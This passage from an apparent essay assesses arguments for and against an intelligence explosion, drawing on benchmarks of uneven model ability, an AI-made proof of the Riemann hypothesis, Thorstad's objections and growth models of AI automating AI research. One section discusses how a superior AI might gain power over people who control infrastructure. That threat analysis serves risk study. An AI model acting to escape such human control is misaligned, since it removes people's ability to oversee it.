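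Some claims survive a change of scale. If a quantity has a finite-time singularity, so does its logarithm. But Ord points out that with other pairs of scales, a singularity can appear on one and not the other. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. As a machine approaches perfection, this time goes to infinity, while the percentage of tasks it gets right rises only to 100. Ord considers the "time horizon" of the evaluation group METR a similar measure. It tracks the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take people. An infinite horizon would mean only that a system could do the benchmark's kinds of task with perfect reliability. It might still be less creative than a person, or unable to keep learning on the job.

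Someone who believes in superintelligence can avoid the problem by describing what the machine would achieve, such as how often it would beat the best experts or how quickly it would finish their work. This is enough to call the machine far more capable than people, but not to extend a curve into the future, because the shape of the curve depends on the choice of scale.

### Uneven ability in 2026

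If ability has many dimensions, a machine could be superhuman in some and poor in others, as today's models are. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The team kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants that changed names or layouts without changing the task. Four people attempted each original question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the team dropped the question if fewer than three succeeded. After further checks, 136 groups of four closely related questions remained.

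Each model answered every question six times. The team used these answers to calculate how often a model would be right on a single try. They also calculated a much stricter score, the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on each of four tries.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all sixteen times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
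| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

In nearly every group, every model got at least one of the sixteen answers right, so the failures mostly reflect inconsistency. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, such as by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning helped much less with these errors. With more time to think, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks.

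People were most accurate on the visual questions and least accurate on the mathematical and symbolic ones, while the models showed the reverse order. In 8% of the models' wrong answers, the model gave the textbook solution to a familiar puzzle in which a detail had been changed, or accepted a false premise.

These results do not show that models are less reliable than people. The team chose the questions because models had failed them, and did not test any person sixteen times. People answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly. If their errors fell at random, they would get sixteen in a row right only about 21% of the time. The same calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra gives about 70%, well below its actual 92.4%, because its errors cluster on a few questions, as people's may too.

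The exam counts against the simplest version of the idea, in which a machine surpasses people on every task at about the same time. The older contrast between narrow and general AI doesn't fit these models either. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, gives Deep Blue as an example of a narrow system because it beats people at chess but cannot apply its ability to unrelated problems. Today's models work in a huge range of fields but have odd weaknesses.

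How much a lasting weakness matters depends on the definition of superintelligence. Good required a machine to surpass people in all intellectual activities, so one such weakness would disqualify it. Bostrom's "practically every field" allows a few. An intelligence explosion requires only the abilities needed to build better AI. Walsh argued in 2016 that these could be missing too, because doing a task well is different from improving one's ability to do it. Better speech recognition, for example, had not led to better learning algorithms. That objection has weakened now that AI does a growing share of AI research, but small weaknesses can still hold up long projects. If nothing catches its errors, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

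The weaknesses are also shrinking. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the strict measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%.

### Markets and firms as superhuman minds

Some writers accept that superhuman intelligence is possible but think it arrived long ago. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argued that the Singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. (A past light-cone contains all the events that could already have affected an observer.) Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, and transformed how people lived and thought. The period also created "vast, inhuman distributed systems" for processing information, by which Shalizi meant markets and bureaucracies. These keep expanding and treat even the people in them as disposable.

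Shalizi introduced the idea that a singularity has already happened as a "semi-crank pet notion", but the economic historian Brad DeLong cites it in his account of how thoroughly work and home life have changed since 1750. It answers well anyone who thinks an unpredictable transformation would be unprecedented. It has less force against Good's argument because, as Yudkowsky told Hanson, nineteenth-century factories produced better machines but not better brains. If Shalizi's idea is right, it should also make another singularity easier to believe in.

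Some writers describe firms, markets and science as superhuman minds, though Shalizi did not call markets intelligent "as we experience intelligence". Chollet built an argument on a similar idea. He thought most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions. In his view, no individual could build a human-level AI, so civilisation as a whole would have to do it. A single AI could not build a better one either, he wrote, "no more than any of us can".

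Organisations achieve things that none of their members could alone, such as designing a modern computer chip, so it matters that Good compared his machine with only a single person. Yudkowsky replied that people combine their thinking very inefficiently, because they can share it only through slow speech and writing. Garry Kasparov, for example, won a game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated online under four chess masters. But chess, unlike chip design, is a task that one person can do alone.

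Yudkowsky's reply is stronger when one considers many machines. A superintelligence might be more like an organisation than one enormous brain. An AI developer can run thousands of copies of its best model, which a company can't do with its best engineer. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that OpenAI reportedly used as many as 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

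That would not make it as manageable as existing organisations. Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning "precedented, therefore harmless". Governments have kept hydrogen bombs under control, but that does not mean they could control a supernova.

### Proofs and new concepts

Klainerman published his essay in October 2026, after AI had solved several famous mathematical problems. He argued that proofs are not the most creative part of mathematics and that nobody has shown how a machine could do the rest, though he did not dispute AI's growing ability to find proofs.

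Developers train a model by adjusting it to reduce a "loss", a number that measures how far its output falls short of a target. Klainerman asked what loss anyone could have written down for discovering calculus, evolution or quantum mechanics. He thought that training can produce unexpected abilities within a space that people have laid out, but that a new scientific framework changes the space. Models also learn from finished texts, which leave out the pictures and hunches that led to the ideas. He therefore expected the major new ideas in AI to keep coming from people.

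He illustrated the difference between proof and understanding with a problem from algebra. In the nineteenth century, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's concepts transformed the subject. Klainerman thought the AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem taught people little about real fluids because the flows it constructed were so physically unrealistic.

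Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted that summer that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. He expected it to produce conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman called the prediction irresponsible and thought that leaving all theorem-proving to AI was "still far from today's reality".

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis states that the important zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers all lie on a single line. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved a weaker result, that no such zero is more than 3/8 away from the line. The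 full proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". But nobody understands the proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Association for Human Mathematics complained in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof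 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that AI companies were putting technical validity ahead of understanding.

The proof therefore fits Klainerman's distinction closely, since it settles whether the hypothesis is true without yet explaining why. It also makes his timing look too cautious, because he expected humans to keep a part in finding proofs for a good while longer. Nobody can say whether the 17.4 million lines contain a new concept until someone works through them.

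The argument about loss functions has a more general weakness, which is that it seems to rule out human beings too. Yudkowsky suggests applying this test to any argument against superhuman AI. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, not for doing calculus, yet it produced Newton, so a simple objective can apparently lead to minds that invent concepts. Klainerman might not accept this, because he believes that the mind explores a mathematical reality beyond the physical world and doubts that its creative abilities can be reduced to algorithms. Readers who don't share that view have less reason to expect a permanent barrier.

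He could still be right about the machines that exist now. A clear counterexample would be a machine-made definition or theory that mathematicians adopt because it helps them think, as they adopted Galois's. Even without producing one, AI could improve a great deal by refining known methods. His argument rules out an intelligence explosion only if the next improvements in AI need new concepts of that kind.

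The Riemann proof also bears on Vinge's claim that people could not follow a superior mind. No human understands the proof, but people have good grounds to believe the result because checking a formal proof is much easier than finding one. However, most plans and scientific theories don't come in a form that a computer can check.

### From intelligence to power

A machine could surpass people at intellectual work and still have little effect on the world. Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. Like Max More in 1998, he pointed out that even a superior mind has to wait for experiments, for example on cells, which take days, months or years to respond. A physicist a thousand times more intelligent than any alive would still need a particle collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something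 out, and somebody must then check whether the omission matters.

Intelligence can still reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose a million hypotheses fit the known facts and each test takes a month. A researcher who tests them one at a time will need about 500,000 tests on average, or 42,000 years. A researcher who can always design a test that rules out half the remaining hypotheses will need twenty, which takes less than two years. Such tests may not exist, and neither researcher can make a test run faster.

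Ord says that even a perfect reasoner would be limited by the need for experiments and by chaos. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, making measurements a thousand times more precise extends a forecast by only ten days, and a million times more precise by twenty. Other intelligent agents can also be hard to predict. Walsh adds the limits of computation, which Michael Nielsen had raised in the 1998 debate.

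In unbalanced games, one side starts so far ahead that skill cannot close the gap. The best chess program would probably lose to a grandmaster if it had to start without its queen and both rooks. People may have a similar advantage over a new AI because they currently own the power stations, laboratories and factories. That advantage shrinks as they hand more of these over to machines, so it depends on people's decisions as well as the AI's ability.

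Ord also describes lower ceilings, set by the available energy, the best possible silicon chips, the limits of neural networks or the lack of suitable training data. An intelligence explosion could stop at any of these, far below perfect reasoning. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the resulting system knew everything when predicting its behaviour.

Yudkowsky accepts that such limits exist but denies that they make superintelligence harmless. He notes that a supernova's heat is also finite but still deadly. Humans face the same laws of physics as chimpanzees and cannot predict the weather a year ahead, but chimpanzees survive largely where people let them. A superior strategy also does not have to look like magic. Someone from 1517 who saw the plans for an air conditioner would not recognise them as a way to cool a house, because they would not know how pressure affects the temperature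 of a gas.

Chollet argued that if intelligence brought power, the people with the highest IQs would have taken over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same design and size, so the differences between people reveal little about what a very different mind could do. Even the most intelligent chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but we can't infer from this whether humans can. This is a good answer to Chollet, but the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show that power would come quickly, since human brains were much the same for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a rocket.

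Yudkowsky did not expect faster thinking to speed up progress by the same factor, even in AI research. He imagined AI researchers who could think a thousand times faster but had to wait for ordinary computers and could not run new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that they might advance the field only fifty times as fast, doing a century's work in two years.

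## Evidence that research gets harder, 2011 to 2024

Much faster thinking might bring only moderately faster progress because researchers have to wait for experiments. Another reason is that they solve the easy problems first. Chalmers took these diminishing returns seriously but had no figures for them. Economists have since measured the effect in several fields, and the philosopher Thorstad has used their results in a detailed case against the intelligence explosion.

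### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011 in answer to Ray Kurzweil, who predicted the Singularity for about 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument that human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware. People could get that software by understanding the brain, copying one, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to work by 2045 because of a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to get any further. Evolution shaped each structure in the brain separately, unlike the billions of identical transistors in a computer.

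The economist Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, saw the same pattern in cancer research and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that the world had been hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he adapted. AI Impacts made the more useful criticism that Allen gave no comparable measures of how fast brain science and AI were moving or how far they had to go, so he could not show that they would fail to reach their goals by a particular date.

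Developers have since built powerful AI by training large neural networks, without first understanding the brain, and they still understand the networks themselves poorly. Allen's forecast for 2045 now looks too pessimistic, although his complexity brake might still slow further progress by machines.

Walsh applied the argument to that later stage in 2016. Unlike Allen, he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that runaway growth in its intelligence would follow. Learning algorithms often reach a plateau on a task, and no amount of tuning gets them past it. Even if the algorithms kept improving exponentially, the problems a machine had to solve to become more intelligent might get harder even faster. Walsh pointed out that people have struggled to improve their own minds. Average IQ scores rose only slowly over the past century, and raising one's own IQ is about as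 slow and painful as it was a hundred years ago.

Walsh also asked why progress should speed up at the human level, which is only one point on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. One answer is that people now do most AI research. A machine that matched them could take over the work, and its owner could make thousands of copies. The human level would therefore matter even if human minds were not special. Progress would depend on both the difficulty of the research and the size of the workforce. Walsh discussed only the difficulty and, like Allen, did not measure it.

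### How much harder research has become

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define it as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. If 100 researchers improve a product by 2% a year, and later it takes 200 to achieve the same 2%, research productivity has halved. They calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

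Their best-known example is Moore's Law. Keeping up the doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found declining research productivity everywhere they looked. The table uses one of their robustness checks, which assumes that researchers' wages grew 1% a year faster and so makes the declines somewhat smaller. The last column is calculated from their estimates of how quickly returns diminish.

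| Field | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 1930–2015 | 4.1% | 5.7 times |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 5.8% | 1.15 times |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | 2.7% | 3 times |
| Corn yields, on two measures of research | 1969–2009 | 5.2% or 8.9% | 14 or 84 times |

Research productivity fell faster each year for chips than for the economy as a whole. Yet each doubling of chip density took only about 15% more research than the last, because the eighteen-fold increase in effort was spread over more than twenty doublings. This supports Yudkowsky's point that chips had improved much faster than the investment in them. The claim that "ideas are getting harder to find" also covers very different cases, since a 15% increase in research per doubling is much easier to overcome than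 a fivefold increase.

The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by this measure, but asks why it should be the benchmark. If a team adds 10 units a year to a stock of 100, the stock grows by 10%. When the stock reaches 200, the same 10 units are only 5%, so the team's measured productivity has halved. If chip density doubled every two years, it increased about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each one added roughly 165,000 times as much density a year at the end as at the beginning.

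Progress can continue even as research productivity falls. The chip industry kept doubling the density of its chips by hiring more people. If it had kept its 1971 workforce, a doubling that once took two years would have taken about 36 by the time density reached its 2014 level. The economist Robert Gordon has predicted "the death of innovation, the end of growth", but the essay *Draft for comment* argues that ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation, and that readers outside academic economics have misunderstood Bloom and colleagues' paper.

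It then matters where the additional researchers come from. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth in world output has accelerated significantly over the last 10,000 years. For most of that time, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop weakened when richer societies began to have fewer children, and income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. AI could restart the loop, because a company can spend its income on more AI workers without waiting for children to grow up.

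### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad divides the singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, which is the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems; a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate; and a claim that the growth will cause a fundamental break in human history. The growth has to continue until the systems are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and one pair of writers he cites sets the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. This version of the idea is so demanding that someone who expects AI to make research ten times as fast and then level off could accept everything Thorstad says.

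Thorstad argues that accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his November 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the version published in 2024. The later word fits his argument better, since most of it concerns the burden of proof. How much evidence to demand depends on how unusual accelerating growth is. In the comments on Harris's summary of the paper, one reader wrote that such growth had been the norm for most of human history. A defender of the paper replied that the fastest sustained growth anyone has seen is exponential, which has a constant rate. Davidson's long view partly supports the reader, but that acceleration took thousands of years and was in economic output, not intelligence.

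Thorstad's next reason is diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He grants that AI might avoid one cause of the decline, the growing difficulty of mastering everything already known, but replacing human researchers with machines would not bring the easy discoveries back.

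Bottlenecks could also slow the process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to almost nothing and the rest cannot shrink at all, the whole runs at most ten times as fast. One commenter on Harris's summary thought this argument would also have ruled out superhuman play at chess and Go, which computers have achieved. Another observed that the ingredients of AI progress can partly replace one another. A developer short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. But computing power itself may have no substitute.

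His fourth reason is that every growth process meets physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. This is a good argument against endless growth, but it offers little evidence about whether growth would end before or after machines had far surpassed people.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period, which he doubts many readers will believe. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, and found that exponential increases in computing power brought only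 linear gains in each field.

The gains in chess and Go are linear only when measured in Elo points, so this argument depends heavily on the choice of scale, as Ord's example showed. Thorstad makes a stronger argument when he asks his opponents to name their own scale and explain why a thousandfold increase on it would bring anything like godlike power.

### Chalmers's and Bostrom's evidence for growth

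After shifting the burden of proof to the explosion's defenders, Thorstad argues that the two leading philosophical defences do not meet it. He objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person covers only the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were most plentiful, so it cannot show that returns would hold up through many generations of machines. He adds that the comparison confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was but designed no computers.

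Thorstad accepts Bostrom's suggestion that more data, better hardware or improvements to a simulated brain could make an AI more capable, but sees no reason to think the gains would be large and sustained enough for an explosion. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might be missing, and that a sufficiently general system might start improving itself rapidly. Thorstad regards both suggestions as restatements of the hope for an explosion. A commenter on Harris's summary asked what evidence, short of the explosion itself, would convince Thorstad. One possible answer is a study of AI software, modelled on Bloom and colleagues', that found the research needed for each doubling was rising only slowly.

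Bostrom's model of explosive growth relies on falling recalcitrance, his term for how hard it is to make a system more intelligent. He inferred the fall from the past improvement of computers, assuming that the effort behind it was constant. Thorstad replies that the effort to improve chips rose eighteen-fold, so recalcitrance must have been rising.

This correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad thinks. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for each additional unit of improvement, not for each doubling. By 2014 each chip researcher was adding about 165,000 times as many units as in 1971, so by this definition chips became much easier to improve, though not quite as quickly as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's conclusion depends on his separate claim that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware improves. If each doubling of chip density adds only a fixed amount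 of intelligence, then recalcitrance did increase, because effort rose eighteen-fold while the gains stayed the same.

### Whether copied workers can keep up

In an intelligence explosion, progress can accelerate even as research gets harder, because each advance also adds researchers. Suppose better software halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, so that a laboratory can run twice as many on the same chips. If the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.15 times as much research as the last, as it did for chip density, it will take only about 57% as long, and progress will accelerate. If it takes 5.7 times as much, as in the US economy, it will take nearly three times as long, and progress will slow down.

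The objection therefore depends on how fast returns diminish, and neither of these two estimates comes from AI software. In the comments on Harris's summary, the defender of Thorstad's paper conceded that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle, because one can always assume that effort grows fast enough to offset them. The defender argued only that someone has to justify this stronger assumption. Economists have since studied when automated research would be enough to offset diminishing returns, for example in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026).

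*Rebooting the singularity*, a 2025 paper by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, answers Thorstad and other sceptics with a mathematical model and evidence from machine learning. It also cites an estimate for software that solves linear programming problems, a standard type of planning calculation. A reader checking the figures found that the estimate's 90% range should run from 0.82 to 2.42. A value above 1 means that the additional workers outpace the difficulty, so the data for that software fit either outcome.

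The same reader disputed the assumption that twice as many copies would do twice as much research, because copies of one program are identical, whereas people bring different training and ideas to a laboratory. One author answered with an imaginary researcher called Ava, whose copies could retrain and develop their own ideas. The author added that a laboratory that kept hiring people would have to settle for less and less talented ones. The reader agreed that a few Avas would be useful but thought a company staffed entirely by them would be "a literal groupthink factory".

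Both are partly right, but the size of the penalty matters more than whether there is one. If doubling the number of copies helped only as much as hiring 50% more researchers, progress would still speed up when each doubling of efficiency was 15% harder than the last. If research got harder at the rate found for the US economy, even perfectly independent copies could not keep up with the rising difficulty.

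*Rebooting the singularity* also defends a weaker version of the hypothesis, with less demanding growth assumptions, that its abstract calls "nearly as worrisome" for AI safety. Thorstad had argued that if superintelligence emerged slowly, rival projects would have more time to compete with it and people more time to react, so anyone predicting a catastrophe would have more to explain. His objections to sustained growth over many orders of magnitude do not show that a shorter burst would be safe.

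### What has changed since Thorstad wrote

Thorstad's point about diminishing returns does not depend on the state of AI in any particular year, but some of his other points do. He wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of performance that grew exponentially. METR's time horizon, introduced in 2025, has grown exponentially, though Ord's reservations about it still apply. When Thorstad wrote, he could also treat AI systems that help improve AI as little more than a hope, but they now do a growing share of the research at leading companies. The open question is how much their work speeds up progress.

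Thorstad also relied on forecasts that Moore's Law would end within the decade. Its end would matter less to an intelligence explosion driven by software than to one that needed ever better chips. Bostrom had given the example of a machine that reads the Library of Congress. Thorstad answered that humanity already had that knowledge and it "has only taken us so far". Events have favoured him on this point, since training on much of the internet has made models far more capable but has not produced a sudden leap to superintelligence.

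## Economic models of the feedback loop, 2017 to 2026

Whether a growing AI workforce can outpace the growing difficulty of research depends on the size of each effect. Economists already had an equation that compares the two effects for human researchers, and in the past decade they have begun to apply it to machines.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces this literature to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They derived conditions under which AI automation could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. Several later models start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995.

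### The growth equation

Jones's equation gives the rate at which researchers add to a stock of ideas:

Ideas added per year = δ × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

A is the existing stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. In models of AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, or how much work a system can do with a given amount of compute.

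The exponent λ accounts for the effort researchers lose by repeating one another's work and having to coordinate. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would find twice as much, but if it is 0.6, they find only about 1.5 times as much. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, A's percentage growth rate falls by about 24% each time A doubles. Economists call these the "stepping-on-toes" and "fishing-out" effects, as Ord explains.

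With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes percentage growth slow down. Jones suggested that the economy had avoided this slowdown because better technology also let the population grow exponentially, which supplied more researchers for the harder problems.

AI offers another source of researchers. If machines do all the research, the amount of labour is the compute available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Ray Solomonoff made much the same substitution in 1985 when he imagined AI systems speeding up computer hardware. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

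Growth in efficiency per year = δ × C<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

Dividing by A turns this into a percentage growth rate, δ × C<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>λ−β</sup>. With compute fixed, only A changes, so the growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, and growth accelerates by itself when it is above one.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. When efficiency doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Because they duplicate some of each other's work, they multiply the growth rate by only 1.52. The remaining problems are also harder, which multiplies the rate by 0.76. The growth rate is then 1.15 times as high, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 1.32, the harder problems multiply it by 0.66,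 and the next doubling takes 1.15 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling | Length if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 | Length if λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| 3rd | 4.5 months | 7.9 months |
| 5th | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |
| 10th | 1.7 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten | 2.9 years | 10.1 years |

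With returns to research of 1.5, efficiency would pass every finite level in just under four years. With returns of 0.67, this would never happen, though efficiency would still rise a thousandfold in about ten years. The early difference would be hard to detect in real data, since the first two doublings take 11.2 months with the higher returns and 12.9 months with the lower.

The ratio λ/β determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference, λ − β. If λ were 0.06 and β 0.04, the returns to research would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take almost 99% as long as the last.

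Researchers can estimate the returns to research before machines take over the work. When growth is steady, the returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort grows by 10% a year and efficiency by 15%, the returns are 1.5. Applying this estimate to AI researchers assumes that what held for human ones will still hold.

### Eth and Davidson's estimates

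Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this method to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating if AI fully automated AI research and the amount of hardware then stopped growing.

Automating AI research would add a large workforce at once. The compute used to train a leading model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and Eth and Davidson expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. They estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that the added workforce might cut the doubling time to a month or two. They acknowledged that the first such systems might think very slowly. If a system needed thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thought, ten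 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

For the returns to research, they relied mainly on estimates by the research group Epoch AI for several kinds of software.

| Software | Estimated returns to research |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (likely range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that test whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
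| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson estimated the last figure themselves. The typical class of algorithms had improved by 28% a year on large problems, about four times the 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson advised readers to be especially skeptical of this estimate.

They gave most weight to image recognition because it was the closest to modern AI. They thought the returns might be double the result, because fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools multiplies the gains from better training. The returns might double again because software also gives models new abilities that efficiency figures miss. This brought their best guess for the returns to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute and their imagined AI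 researchers would not.

If the first doubling took a month, the software would become about thirteen times as efficient in the first year at the lower end of that range, while at the upper end its efficiency would pass every finite level in under four months. Eth and Davidson concluded that a software-driven explosion was "at least decently likely" if nobody acted to prevent it, but that nobody could be confident either way.

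This conclusion depends more on the adjustments than on the measurements. Holding hardware fixed halves the estimated range, and halving the image-recognition estimate alone would give 0.7, too low for an explosion. The result rises above one only with the allowances for new abilities and for gains that multiply, and those allowances are informed guesses. The data also mostly describe the compute needed to train AI systems, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run them.

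Eth and Davidson's examples show large improvements on both sides of the threshold. If the first doubling took a month and the returns were 3, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These figures leave out duplication. With λ at 0.6 and the same returns, they would be about 23, 17, 13 and 10 days. If the returns were 0.7, progress would slow down from the start, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, so even a loop that fails to sustain itself could change AI a great deal before it faded.

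They also expected the returns to fall eventually, because fixed hardware must have some physical limit. Like Chalmers, they saw no reason for that limit to lie just above the human level.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Economists who model the feedback loop do not all mean the same thing by "recursive self-improvement". In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham explain that some people, such as Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, use the term whenever a model's abilities feed back into better models. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for fully autonomous improvement. Recursive self-improvement has been happening for years under the loosest of these definitions but has not begun under the strictest.

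Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, surveyed the vocabulary and found that writers had coined most of its terms once and never used them again. In their joint paper, Cunningham and colleagues avoid giving "recursive self-improvement" a technical meaning and separate three other ideas:

- AI research is *automatable* when AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. Companies might still employ people.
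- Progress shows *self-sustaining acceleration* when AI is enough to speed it up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute.
- An *intelligence explosion* happens when AI capabilities go to infinity in a finite time.

In the Jones equation, complete automation would not produce self-sustaining acceleration if λ were below β. Cunningham and colleagues use this point against Good's 1965 argument. They define an intelligence explosion much more strictly than most people do, because they require a finite-time singularity.

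*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes another test, which requires each system in turn to help build a successor that needs less work to achieve a similar further gain, or that achieves more from the same resources. Progress could accelerate without passing this test. In the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling requires about 1.7 times as many researcher-hours as the last, but it takes less time because twice as many AI researchers are working on it.

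### A loop with measurable parts

Eth and Davidson considered a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues built a model that also covers the present, when AI does only part of it. They describe each link in the loop by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

Their basic model has two loops. Better software affects how easily researchers find the next improvement, and it also makes AI more capable, which helps with the search. The strength of each loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and progress accelerates by itself if the two strengths add up to more than one. In Jones's equation with AI labour, the direct loop contributes 1 − β and the loop through AI contributes λ, so the total is above one exactly when λ is greater than β.

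To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this condition into three factors:

Loop strength = returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency

The loop sustains itself if its strength is above 1. The model sets the returns to research at 1, because both software efficiency and research effort seem to have roughly tripled each year. It measures how capability responds to efficiency with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

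If returns are 1, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. Spread over 4.5 points, that doubling is a rise of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

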